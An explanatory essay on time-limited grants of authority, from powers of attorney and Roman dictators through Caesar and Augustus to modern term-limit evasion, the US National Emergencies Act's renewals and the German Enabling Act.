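# Time-limited grants of authority in political and legal history, and whether they held

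## What is a time-limited grant of authority, and when has it held?

In a time-limited grant, one party gives another authority on terms that fix when it ends. Athens limited each citizen to two years on its governing council in a lifetime, as Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins recount in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011). Roman dictators took command in emergencies on the understanding that they would stand down afterward. Today legislatures pass laws with expiry dates, and most presidential constitutions cap the number of terms. Private people do something similar with a power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another in legal matters.

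A woman who moves abroad in January with a house still to sell might sign a power of attorney that lets her brother sell it and states that the power ends on June 30. She is the grantor, the person or body that gives the authority. A people, a legislature or a company can also be a grantor. Her brother is the holder, the person, body or system that exercises the authority. Lawyers call her the principal and him her agent. This differs from an "AI agent", which is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf over many steps.

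June 30 is a date limit, which ends the authority on a set day or after a set period. The sale is a task limit, which ends the authority when a stated job is done. American state law recognizes both. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority*, a power ends under its own terms or when its purpose "is accomplished." The Michigan Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agents authority* (2023) confines the task limit to powers meant only for "a specified, limited purpose." The house sale is such a purpose, so if the brother sells in March, his authority ends then.

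If June 30 passes without a buyer and neither of them does anything, the authority lapses, meaning that it ends because nobody renewed it. If the sister had left out the date, the same inaction would have left the authority in force. Under Ohio's version of the statute, reproduced in Trellis' *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, an agent's authority continues "notwithstanding a lapse of time" until a listed event ends it.

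The default at expiry is whether the authority ends or continues if nobody acts by the deadline. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. It matters because acting is hard. When the first United States Congress debated an end date for its import tax, some members thought the date was pointless because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. An end date shifts the difficulty to those who want the law to continue.

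### Why grantors set time limits

A grantor may choose badly, and an end date caps the cost of the mistake. Gersen sets out the arithmetic for laws. Suppose a law yields a benefit v in every period, and people value each later period at a fraction δ of the one before. A law that lasts forever is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, which comes to v/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, that is 10v. A law that lasts three periods is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v. Read v as a harm, and the limit has removed almost three quarters of the loss. It would have removed the same share of the gain from a good law, so the case for a limit is best when the grantor is least sure of the choice. (The sums assume that nobody repeals the permanent law or renews the temporary one. Both happen.)

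The same figures suggest why people accept a large grant of authority more readily when it has an end date. Opponents have less to lose, and they know they will get another chance to fight it. Gersen thinks temporary laws are almost certainly easier to pass. Similarly, a guaranteed vacancy gives rivals for an office a reason to accept the incumbent and wait. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that this works even in autocracies, where politicians have less reason to plot a coup if they expect the top post to open up.

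An end date also forces a review. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in *Federalist* 26, a newspaper essay written to win support for the United States Constitution, defending the clause that limits army funding to two years at a time. Congress would have to hold a new formal, public vote on whether to keep an army, and each vote would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. An army big enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so anyone plotting to build one would have to hold a majority together through repeated votes. Gersen is less confident. If temporary laws pass more easily and legislators scrutinize renewals less closely, a series of them could keep a bad policy going longer than a single permanent law would.

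The holder's position also tends to strengthen with time. Versteeg and colleagues describe how a long-serving president can fill courts and agencies with loyal appointees until the presidency controls the bodies meant to check it. Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warned that under a long-serving ruler "the people become accustomed to obeying him." He later argued for a presidency for life in Bolivia while he held the office.

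The usual drawback of a time limit is that it can leave work unfinished. Say the brother finds a buyer in June but the closing falls on July 10, when he can no longer sign the deed. His sister can renew his authority, meaning extend it by the prescribed procedure, but if he cannot reach her, the sale may collapse. Congress anticipated this problem when it passed a five-year Bankruptcy Act in 1800, and provided that bankruptcy commissions already issued could still be completed after the act expired. It repealed the act after three years.

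Hamilton argued that limits on presidential service would force leaders out of posts where they might be needed in an emergency. He also expected a president whose time was running out during a war to use the war as a reason to stay. Unfinished work is therefore a real drawback of time limits, but leaders can also use it as an excuse to break them.

### Five outcomes

When a limit falls due, or the holder sees it approaching, one of five things happens.

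- Surrender on time or early. The brother stops acting on June 30, or sooner because he has sold the house. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, finds no Mexican president who has outstayed the one-term limit in the constitution of 1917.
- Renewal in due form. The sister signs a new paper for another six months. By the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on temporary laws that were due for renewal.
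- Change of the rule. The brother talks his sister into striking out the date. Gerardo Machado, elected president of Cuba on a promise to serve one term, said in 1927 that accepting re-election would dishonor him. A year later, after a semi-legal revision of the constitution, he took a second term, of six years instead of four.
- Reinterpretation of the rule. The brother decides that the six months began when the paper reached him in February. In October 2009 the constitutional chamber of Nicaragua's supreme court declared the country's presidential term limits unconstitutional.
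- Open breach. The brother signs a deed in August without any legal ground. Versteeg and colleagues cite nine cases of leaders who ignored a constitutional limit outright between 1870 and 1993, and their own survey, which runs from 2000 to 2018, turned up none.

Evasion occurs when the holder keeps power past the limit by changing, reinterpreting or working around the rule. Some workarounds look like giving up power, as when Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency on schedule in 2008 but kept control through his successor, Dmitry Medvedev.

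In the older record, it can also be hard to tell evasion from open breach. Elkins counts 41 Latin American leaders who served longer than the constitution in force at their inauguration allowed. Of these, 13 were helped by an amendment or a new constitution that loosened the limit. Another 14 governed under a new constitution with the same limit, and they probably claimed that their time in office had started again. The remaining third show no link to any constitutional text. Some of them may have relied on an emergency decree or a compliant court, and Elkins suspects that a fair number simply stayed. In their worldwide sample, Ginsburg and colleagues likewise had to group leaders who disregarded the constitution with leaders whose method they could not establish.

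### Obeying a limit and serving its purpose

"Held" can mean that the holder obeyed the limit or that the limit served its purpose, and a case can pass one test and fail the other. If the sister renews her brother's six-month authority fifty times, always on time and in the proper form, he will have had it for more than twenty-five years without breaking a rule. The limit will have served its purpose if she read and thought about each renewal, but if she signed whatever he sent her, it will only have created paperwork.

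The number of renewals does not show whether each renewal was a real decision or a formality. In 1717 Maryland passed a temporary law on quitrents, the fixed dues that landholders owed to the colony's proprietor. The assembly renewed it repeatedly until 1733, when the lower house refused, which is good evidence that renewal was a real decision, at least by the end. Congress has periodically extended a package of temporary tax provisions since the late 1970s. To judge those extensions, one would want to know how often legislators dropped or rewrote a provision, and how carefully they reviewed the package before voting.

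Scholars disagree about whether lawfully extending a term limit is a problem. Ginsburg and colleagues treat the limit as a kind of default that a leader may overcome with enough political support, and they regard extension by constitutional amendment as relatively unproblematic. Elkins, one of those co-authors, argues that an amendment that frees the sitting president from the limit is still an evasion, because it breaks the terms on which that president took office. He adds that leaders who rewrite constitutions to stay in office weaken documents that might have restrained the next leader.

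Ginsburg and colleagues found 352 leaders since 1875 who served until they reached their term limit, of whom 71 stayed on, a failure rate of 20 percent. If the 29 who amended the constitution are not counted as failures, the rate drops to 12 percent.

I̶t̶ ̶d̶e̶p̶e̶n̶d̶s̶

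## Did Roman dictators give up power on time?

Between 501 and 202 BC, the Roman Republic gave emergency command to a dictator about once every four years, and none of these men used it to seize control of the state. Modern leaders have a worse record, since a fifth of those Ginsburg and colleagues counted stayed past their term limits. However, the Roman evidence is much poorer, and historians disagree about what the limit on a dictator was. After 202 BC, the office fell out of use for more than a century. Two generals, Sulla and Julius Caesar, later revived the title on very different terms, and Caesar still held it when he died.

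Rome normally had two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. That made it hard for either to become king, but it could also leave the city without a clear commander during an invasion. A dictator had no colleague of equal rank.

### How a dictator took office and left it

The Senate, a council of former officials that advised the consuls but could not command them, usually began the process by recommending that they name a dictator. In *The Roman Dictatorship*, the historian Bret Devereaux knows of only one occasion when the consuls resisted, in 431 BC, and they soon gave way. One consul then chose the dictator, alone and at night. If both consuls were in the city and could not agree, they drew lots to decide who would choose.

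A consul could pick anyone except himself as dictator. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher to name a dictator after he bungled a campaign, and he angrily chose his own freedman, a former slave. The uproar forced the freedman to resign. An assembly of citizens may also have voted to confirm a new dictator's power of command, but it is not known to have ever refused. The dictator then appointed a deputy, the master of the horse.

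A Roman dictator had a stated task, called his *causa*. Usually it was to fight a war, for which the formula was *rei gerundae causa*, which Devereaux translates as "for the business to be done." Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away, or hammered a ritual nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off plague. The *causa* restricted what the dictator could do with his power, and custom required him to resign once he had finished the task. Manius Valerius, whom the consuls named in 494 BC during a war and a revolt over debt, won the war and urged the Senate to compromise with the debtors. When it refused, he told the senators that he could not settle the quarrel as dictator, and resigned.

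A consul's authority lapsed automatically at the end of the year. In *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, Vervaet (2018) follows the legal historian Ugo Coli in arguing that a dictator instead remained in office until he formally resigned, even if he had finished the job or used up his time. Romans would have condemned him for staying, but on this view the system relied on him to end his own authority.

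### The record from 501 to 202 BC

Historians disagree on how many dictators there were. Devereaux counts roughly 70 men who served about 85 terms. Mark Wilson, in *Dictator*, also finds at least 85 uses of the office. The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, counts 88 dictatorships up to 202 BC, and elsewhere cites a total of 94 recorded dictators.

Some of the difference comes from counting men in one case and terms in the other, since several men served more than once. For a few years, it is also uncertain who held the office. The total of 94 may include Sulla and Caesar, who together held at least five appointments. A larger problem is that some of the early dictatorships may never have happened. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, a web page on the period, quotes the judgment that only the first of the five dictatorships credited to the general Camillus between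 396 and 367 BC has a serious claim to be historical.

The most famous case of a dictator resigning early comes from this doubtful period. In 458 BC, the story goes, the Aequi had trapped a consul's army in the hills east of Rome. The Senate's messengers found Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus working on his farm and told him he was dictator. He rescued the army and resigned after fifteen days. He, or perhaps a relative, became dictator again in 439 BC and resigned after 21 days. Livy, the main source, wrote more than four centuries later and wanted to give his readers models of good conduct, so the details deserve little trust.

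The record becomes more reliable after 366 BC. Wilson lists only 20 dictatorships in the earlier period, about a quarter of his total. Marcus Fabius Buteo is a good example from the later period. He became dictator in 216 BC to fill the empty seats in the Senate after Hannibal's army had killed many senators at Cannae. According to Livy, he read out the new names, resigned immediately, sent away his official attendants and walked off into the crowd.

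Devereaux thinks that dictators normally gave up power early and that Cincinnatus was unusual only for his extreme speed. Dictators had reason to resign early because their terms were so short that they gained little by serving them in full, while a quick success followed by a conspicuous resignation helped their reputations.

There was at least one exception. A review of Wilson's book, also titled *Dictator* (2022), reports that among 66 cases he found a single dictator who tried to stay beyond his mandate. This is probably Lucius Manlius, whose task in 363 BC was to hammer in the ritual nail. He also wanted to lead an army against the neighboring Hernici, and began raising troops. The tribunes, ten officials who protected ordinary citizens and could veto other magistrates, opposed him until he resigned. He faced prosecution the next year.

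### Was there a six-month limit?

According to most modern accounts, a dictator could serve for six months at most. The nineteenth-century German historian Theodor Mommsen wrote that a dictatorship ended after six months or when the consul who had named the dictator left office, whichever came first. The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman also treats the formal limits as strict.

Ancient writers give the limit as six months. Livy says that Cincinnatus received the office for six months and resigned on the sixteenth day. Appian, a historian of the second century AD, writes that dictators used to serve "for six months only." Cassius Dio, writing a century later, reports a speech of 67 BC in which the senator Quintus Catulus opposed a three-year command against pirates. Catulus proposed a dictator instead, provided that he served no longer than the traditional six months. But all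 three historians wrote long after the last ordinary dictator left office in 202 BC, and some scholars doubt that Dio's speech reproduces what Catulus said.

The legal historian Marc de Wilde found that six of the 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed in office significantly longer than six months. Van den Berge notes that no surviving source mentions a controversy about any of them. De Wilde concludes that the absolute six-month limit Mommsen described did not exist, and that the Romans instead expected a dictator to stay no longer than necessary.

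Wilson calls the six-month term a myth. In *Dictator*, he says that such a limit may have bound the first dictators, but that it fell out of use because they set a stricter example by resigning as soon as they had finished. He adds that Sulla would never have risked breaking a real six-month rule, since this could have invalidated everything he did as dictator. That argument is weak, because Sulla took office under a special law that gave his acts the force of statute, and nobody in Rome could challenge them.

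The silence about the six long terms is better evidence, because Romans did quarrel over overstaying in another office. Censors, who kept the citizen rolls, could serve at most eighteen months. In 310 BC the censor Appius Claudius refused to leave when his time was up, although his colleague had resigned on time. According to Livy, Appius argued that the law bound only the censors in office when it passed. A tribune tried to have him arrested. If six months had been an equally firm limit for dictators, we would expect at least one similar story about a dictator.

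Six cases are few, though, and some of the longest recorded terms are suspect. The official Roman lists include four years between 333 and 301 BC in which a dictator supposedly governed without consuls. Most historians think someone inserted these years later to make the chronology work. If any of de Wilde's six cases depend on them, there is less evidence against the rule.

Vervaet takes a middle position. He accepts that military dictators could serve for at most six months and had to resign by then even if the war was still going on. But he thinks the Senate or the people could always authorize a dictator to continue. That would explain the silence, since a dictator who stayed on with permission had done nothing wrong. It would also mean that the grantor could waive the limit informally.

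Nobody is sure why the dictator's term was set at six months. One explanation is that the summer campaigning season lasted about that long. Ridley reports another explanation, which goes back to the historian Barthold Niebuhr, that Rome and its Latin neighbors shared command of a joint army and each held it for half the year.

Six months was probably a customary maximum that few dictators came near. A dictator who resigned after three weeks because the enemy had gone home was obeying the limit set by his task. His case is little evidence of whether he would have resigned when the six months were up.

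### Trust and structure

If the deadline did little to restrain dictators, something else must have done so. De Wilde argues in *The Dictator's Trust* (2012) that moral and religious norms mattered as much as formal limits. The most important was *fides*, the duty to keep faith with people who trusted you. Romans worshipped Fides as a goddess and built her a temple near Jupiter's on the Capitol. A magistrate who broke faith could also be tried, as the commander Servius Sulpicius Galba was around 150 BC for his treatment of the Lusitanians, a people of the Iberian peninsula. Van den Berge thinks informal restraints probably mattered more than formal ones.

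The evidence that Roman dictators gave up power on time comes largely from stories about virtue. In one, a schoolmaster in a besieged town hands his pupils to the Roman general Camillus as hostages. Camillus has the boys whip their teacher back home, which impresses the townspeople so much that they surrender. Such stories show what later Romans admired, but not why a particular dictator resigned. Cicero's best-known remarks on *fides* (good faith) come from *On Duties*, which he wrote in 44 BC, the year Caesar became dictator for life, so Romans could still describe the norm after it had stopped restraining their generals.

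Devereaux attributes the record to the limits on a dictator's power. The consuls and other magistrates stayed in office and had no reason to cooperate with him if he announced that he was staying on. The tribunes were outside his control. He could propose laws to an assembly but could not make them by himself. (The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar has identified seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, so this was a real power.) To keep him in power, his soldiers would have had to help abolish the assemblies in which they voted. They were citizens who would soon go home to their farms, and he had too little time to win their personal loyalty.

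This account predicts that the danger would come from commanders who kept the same army for years, and it did. But it does not replace the time limit or the norm as an explanation. Devereaux's argument is partly circular, because it uses dictators' short commands to explain why they gave up power, when those commands were short because dictators resigned quickly. He also gives weight to the Roman elite's willingness to compromise, which is close to what de Wilde means by trust. The two accounts are compatible if custom led dictators to leave early and the other magistrates made staying look hopeless.

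### The board that would not leave

Roman tradition also included a time-limited grant that failed badly. In 451 BC, according to Livy, the Romans suspended the consuls and tribunes and gave their powers for one year to a board of ten men, the decemvirs, who were to write down the laws. Citizens could not appeal the board's decisions. The board produced ten tables of law and left on time. Because the code seemed incomplete, the Romans elected a second board for the following year. Its leader, Appius Claudius, had also served on the first.

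The second board added two more tables. When its year ended in 449 BC, it stayed in office without holding elections. When pressed to resign, its members said they would stay until the laws they had been elected to write had passed. Their authority was limited by both a date and a task, and they used the unfinished task as an excuse to ignore the date. Appius then tried to get possession of a young woman, Verginia, through a rigged lawsuit, and her father killed her rather than hand her over. The army and much of the population withdrew from the city, and the board finally gave up power.

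Many historians doubt that the second board of decemvirs behaved as Livy describes, or that it existed at all. The story matters mainly because of how Niccolò Machiavelli used it in his *Discourses on Livy*, around 1517. He asked why the dictatorship had helped Rome and the decemvirs had harmed it, when the Romans had created both lawfully. He answered that a dictator served for a short time, for one purpose, and alongside the consuls, the tribunes and the Senate, who kept their own authority and could watch him. A dictator could do nothing that "might diminish the state," such as taking power away from the Senate or the people. But the Romans had removed everyone who might have forced the decemvirs to leave office.

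Machiavelli added that unrestricted authority is always dangerous when granted for a long time, and he considered a year long. By that standard, the decemvirs' one-year limit was a poor safeguard even before they broke it. His explanation is close to Devereaux's, and it does not depend on whether dictators had exactly six months.

### How commands grew longer

The Romans began to extend military commands in 327 BC. The consul Publilius Philo was besieging a Greek city near modern Naples, and his one-year term was about to end. The Romans let him continue "in place of a consul" until he had finished the war, so they didn't have to change generals during the siege. This formal renewal, called *prorogatio* or prorogation, solved the problem of work left unfinished when a term ends, but it replaced a fixed end date with a task that could take years.

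As Rome's wars moved to Spain, Greece and Africa, prorogation became routine and made dictators unnecessary. Like a dictator, a proconsul (a man who held a consul's powers without being consul) had one assigned task, and no colleague could veto him within his province. Rome could also have several proconsuls at once. Another reason, according to Wilson's *Dictator*, is that leading senators preferred to share important commands among themselves and were reluctant to entrust so much to one man. Unlike a dictator, however, a proconsul was under no pressure to finish quickly and give up his command.

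Machiavelli blamed the Republic's fall on two things, the conflict over land reform and the prolonging of military commands. He argued that the longer a general stayed with his army, the more the soldiers forgot the Senate and thought of him as their leader. He contrasted this with an earlier occasion when the tribunes extended their own terms and the Senate responded by offering to extend Cincinnatus's consulship. Cincinnatus refused because he did not want to add another bad example.

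By the end of the second century BC, a general could stay in command for years without a break, as Gaius Marius did from 107 to 100. In his speech of 67 BC, Catulus cited Marius and Sulla as warnings that people who have held power for a long time are not willing "to abide by ancestral custom." The assembly created the command against the pirates anyway and gave it to Pompey.

### Sulla: no deadline, but a resignation

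Lucius Cornelius Sulla had led the same army for about five years when he brought it back to Italy in 83 BC to fight the faction that controlled Rome. He won the following year. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate appointed an *interrex*, a temporary official whose only job was to hold elections. On Sulla's orders, the interrex instead had an assembly pass a law making Sulla dictator, while Sulla's troops were killing his opponents.

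Sulla's stated task was to write laws and set the Republic in order. He could legislate without an assembly and put citizens to death without appeal, and the tribunes could not stop him. The law set no end date for his dictatorship, and only Sulla could decide when his task was complete. Vervaet argues that the law still followed custom in one respect, because Sulla was expected to resign when he had restored the Republic.

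Sulla did resign, and historians have proposed dates from the middle of 81 to the summer of 79 BC. François Hinard argued for June 1, 81, which would mean that Sulla respected the six-month limit. Vervaet replies that Cicero's defense speech for Sextus Roscius places Sulla in command at a siege months later. He thinks Sulla gave up power in stages, letting the consuls resume their usual duties in 81, serving as consul himself while still dictator in 80, and resigning the dictatorship early in 79.

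Appian writes that when Sulla gave up the dictatorship, he offered to explain his actions to anyone who asked, sent away his attendants and bodyguards, and walked around the Forum with a few friends while the crowd stared. Only a boy dared to insult him, and followed him home. Sulla said that this boy would stop anyone else from giving up such power.

Sulla's case shows that a dictator can give up power without a deadline and with nobody able to force him, but it is poor evidence that a task limit works on its own. Vervaet thinks Sulla believed in the Republic and had to step down if his reforms were to last. He could also do so safely, because he had killed or exiled most of his enemies and, according to Appian, had settled veterans from 23 legions across Italy. His colleagues began repealing parts of his program before he died in 78 BC, but the precedent that a general could obtain a dictatorship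 by force lasted longer.

### Caesar's deadline in Gaul

In 59 BC an assembly gave Julius Caesar command in northern Italy and the eastern Adriatic for five years. The Senate added southern Gaul, and from there he conquered the rest of Gaul. A law of 55 BC extended his command by another five years, but historians still argue about when it ended. Some add the new term to the old one, so that the command ended at the start of March 49 BC. Others count the new term from 55 BC, so that it ended in 50 BC. A third group thinks the law contained no end date and only barred the Senate from discussing a successor before March 1, 50 BC.

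The date mattered because Caesar's enemies intended to prosecute him once he became a private citizen. He planned to go straight from his command to a second consulship, and a law of 52 BC allowed him to run for it without coming to Rome. Under the usual procedure, his replacement would probably not have arrived until Caesar was ready to take office. But also in 52 BC, Pompey, by then his rival, changed how Rome appointed governors, so a successor could arrive much sooner.

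Each side could therefore claim to be defending the law. In a letter of December 50 BC, Cicero imagined telling Caesar that his term had ended. Caesar later complained that his enemies had robbed him of six months of a command the people had given him. In January 49 the Senate ordered him to dismiss his army by a fixed date. Two tribunes vetoed the order, the Senate declared an emergency, and Caesar marched into Italy.

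Caesar had led his army without a break since 58 BC and was unlikely to give it up on any date that exposed him to trial, so a clearer deadline would probably not have prevented the war. The unclear deadline did give him a respectable argument to offer to soldiers and undecided citizens.

### Four dictatorships

Caesar held the dictatorship four or five times, depending on how one counts the yearly terms. He first held it late in 49 BC, used it mainly to hold elections, and resigned after eleven days. This was close to the old practice, although he had gained the office through a law and had an army behind him. In the autumn of 48, after defeating Pompey, he became dictator again for a year. In 46 he received the office for ten years. Early in 44 he became *dictator perpetuo*, usually translated as "dictator for life."

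Modern accounts differ on how long Caesar's terms were in the middle years. The ancient evidence points to longer terms than the six-month renewals that Devereaux supposes. Dio and Plutarch both say that the appointment of 48 BC was for a full year and that this had never happened before. The ten-year grant seems to have consisted of one-year dictatorships that the Senate voted in advance, since Caesar's later coins number a third and a fourth.

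Vervaet sees Caesar's yearly term as the decisive break with tradition, more so than anything Sulla had done. Every earlier dictator, including Sulla, had a task to finish. Caesar made the dictatorship a regular post limited by date instead of by task. Because he controlled the people who could renew his term, the date limit did not restrain him.

*Dictator* reports Wilson's view that *perpetuo* may have meant "without interruption", so that Caesar could still have resigned when he chose. If so, it reassured few Romans. Some senators who supported him had probably hoped that he would eventually step down as Sulla had, but Caesar reportedly said that Sulla did not know his ABCs when he gave up the dictatorship. Caesar died on March 15, 44 BC, within weeks of taking the new title. His former deputy Mark Antony then had the office abolished and made accepting it punishable by death.

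### Five years at a time, then ten

In November 43 BC, Antony, Caesar's heir Octavian and Marcus Lepidus had an assembly appoint them as a board of three, the triumvirs, to set the Republic in order. Sulla had been given the same task, but this grant was limited to five years. The term ran out at the end of 38 without being renewed, and the triumvirs carried on. In 37 they met near Tarentum, in southern Italy, and agreed to continue for another five years.

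Most historians put the end of this second term on December 31, 33 BC, while Vervaet places it a year later. Lepidus had already lost his position, and Antony kept using the title. Octavian stopped using it and called himself consul, but he kept his armies and defeated Antony in 31 BC.

Whether this was an open breach depends on how the office ended. Vervaet argues that triumvirs, like dictators, held office until they resigned, so Octavian was legally still a triumvir until he stepped down in January 27 BC. Frolov (2024), in *The Triumvirate rei publicae constituendae, ἀντάρχοντες in an Inscription from Aphrodisias*, disputes the idea that triumvirs could lawfully stay past the term in the statute. Vervaet's reading awkwardly implies that Octavian spent years avoiding a title that embarrassed him and then made a public show of giving it up. It also leaves the purpose of the five-year limit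 unclear, since the holders could stay in office until they chose to resign.

That same month, Octavian offered to return all his powers to the Senate and the people. They gave him most of the provinces that had armies, and the name Augustus. According to Dio, he accepted the provinces for only ten years, to avoid looking like a king, and promised to return them early if he pacified them before then. Having learned from Caesar's mistake, he refused the dictatorship when the Romans offered it to him in 22 BC.

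Augustus never gave up the provinces as a whole. Dio lists five renewals, two for five years and three for ten, and Augustus died in AD 14 with most of the last one still to run. He observed every deadline and each extension followed the proper procedure, so in that formal sense the limit held for forty years. But the Senate had no realistic way to refuse, so the renewals no longer gave anyone a chance to take the power back. Dio says later emperors received their powers for life but still held a festival every ten years, as if to mark a renewal.

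## Do emergency powers end when their deadlines arrive?

Emergency powers often outlast their first deadline, usually because someone lawfully renews them. Unlike Augustus's Senate, most modern legislatures can refuse a president or prime minister, but whether they refuse depends partly on what happens to the powers if the legislature does nothing.

About nine in ten national constitutions provide for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016. A declaration typically shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive, and lets the government restrict some rights. These powers are meant to be temporary, as the Roman dictatorship was.

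### Who has to act

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, any action needs 51 votes. An emergency power is about to reach its deadline, and 45 members want to keep it, 45 want to end it, and ten are absent. Both sides are six votes short, so the power ends if the law requires a vote to extend it and continues if the law requires a vote to end it.

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the U.S. president control wages and prices for about three years, and it expired automatically in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Another federal law lets the president take over the police force of Washington, D.C., for 30 days, and only Congress can extend the takeover.

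Donald Trump used the police law in August 2025. As the deadline approached, he said that if Congress did not extend his control, he would declare a national emergency and keep it anyway. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that a national emergency gives the president access to powers in 137 statutory provisions, none of which covers the Washington police. Congress did not vote to extend the takeover, and it ended in September.

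The threat still shows that when Trump faced a deadline he could not extend by himself, he looked for a different emergency power that he could renew without Congress.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s the United States had four declared emergencies in force, none with an end date. The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. A Senate committee counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra authority in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on the four declarations.

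Under the National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency must name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends on each anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, he publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Congress can vote to end an emergency at any time, and each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider doing so. Neither house held such a vote until 2019.

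The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* describes the president's emergency declarations as expiring after a year by default. But the president, who holds the power, can also renew it just by signing a short notice, while anyone who wants to stop him has to get a measure through both houses of Congress. In practice, these emergencies continue unless Congress votes to end them.

The 1976 act originally let simple majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a man whose deportation the House of Representatives had ordered by its own resolution, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that Congress now needs a two-thirds majority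 in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If all 100 senators vote, 34 are enough to sustain a veto.

In 2019, after Congress had repeatedly refused to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, Donald Trump declared an emergency and used military construction money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. A second attempt to end the emergency that autumn also failed. Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president, and Trump declared it again on the first day of his second term.

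Congress has ended only one emergency, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to let the emergency end the following month.

### Fifty emergencies

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. At least 47 appear to be in force, and the status of about seven more is unclear. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* (2026) reports that Trump declared another in August, over foreign equipment in the power grid. That brings the number in force to roughly fifty.

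The oldest U.S. national emergency still in effect dates from November 14, 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property after militants took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). By November 2026 it had lasted 47 years. The White House's latest notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

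Other renewals are harder to connect to a crisis. In 2014 Barack Obama revoked the substantive provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi assets but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had based on a trade-deficit emergency. He ended the tariffs and renewed the emergency a month later. In December he renewed an emergency over drug trafficking with a notice that also reported a 14 percent fall in overdose deaths, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026).

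George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it is now in its twenty-sixth year. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) covers the latest renewal notice. Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, writes in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that the extraordinary powers Bush invoked "have become ordinary."

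Most of these emergencies, though, exist to support economic sanctions under a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the list as a whole is not a record of presidents defying Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congress had never tried to end an emergency that used this law until 2023, and it has often told presidents to impose sanctions under it. Congress seems to have wanted a permanent power to impose sanctions, and the yearly emergency notice is the paperwork that comes with it. But a president who wants something Congress has refused can renew an emergency just as easily.

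Some emergencies do lapse. One over Russian uranium, declared in 2000, expired in June 2013, but only after Obama had declared a new one that protected the same property. The Brennan Center could find no renewal or termination for the swine flu emergency of 2009, or for two that Trump declared in 2020 over critical minerals and the power grid. It also considers an emergency over Iranian oil to have technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House was late with the notice. These lapses happened because a president had lost interest in the power, replaced it, or missed the deadline, not because anyone in Congress ended it.

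Reformers want emergency declarations to expire unless Congress approves them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, has proposed a limit of about 20 days without approval, and a vote by Congress on every yearly renewal. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, also favors short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by the courts. A president would probably veto any such law, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority to pass it, which it cannot get even to end a single emergency.

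### When the legislature says yes

Moving the decision to a legislature helps only if the legislature can say no. On March 23, 1933, the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against. The act let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. It was due to end on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another government took office. Storm troopers filled the building during the vote, and the police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding.

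By the time the Enabling Act's deadline came, the Nazis had banned every other party. The Reichstag renewed the act in January 1937 for another four years, and in January 1939 it moved the end date to May 10, 1943. On that day Hitler extended the powers himself, by a decree with no end date. He said he would have the Reichstag confirm the decree, but the Reichstag never met again. The first two extensions followed the proper form, but the third came close to an open breach because the holder of the powers granted it to himself.

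Germany had used enabling acts before 1933. An act passed in December 1923, during the hyperinflation, let a minority government issue decrees until February 15, 1924, and lapsed on that date. The same constitution was in force in 1933, but the government in 1924 still faced rival parties that could refuse to extend its powers. Hitler's government also relied on a decree of February 1933 that suspended civil liberties "until further notice." Both that decree and the 1933 enabling act, despite its four-year limit, remained in force until the regime fell in 1945.

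In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, El Salvador's legislature suspended several rights for 30 days, the constitutional maximum for a single decree. Police could hold people for up to 15 days, instead of three, without bringing them before a judge. By the end of 2025, the legislature had renewed the measure more than forty times, and the government had arrested over 80,000 people. Human rights groups have documented torture and deaths in custody.

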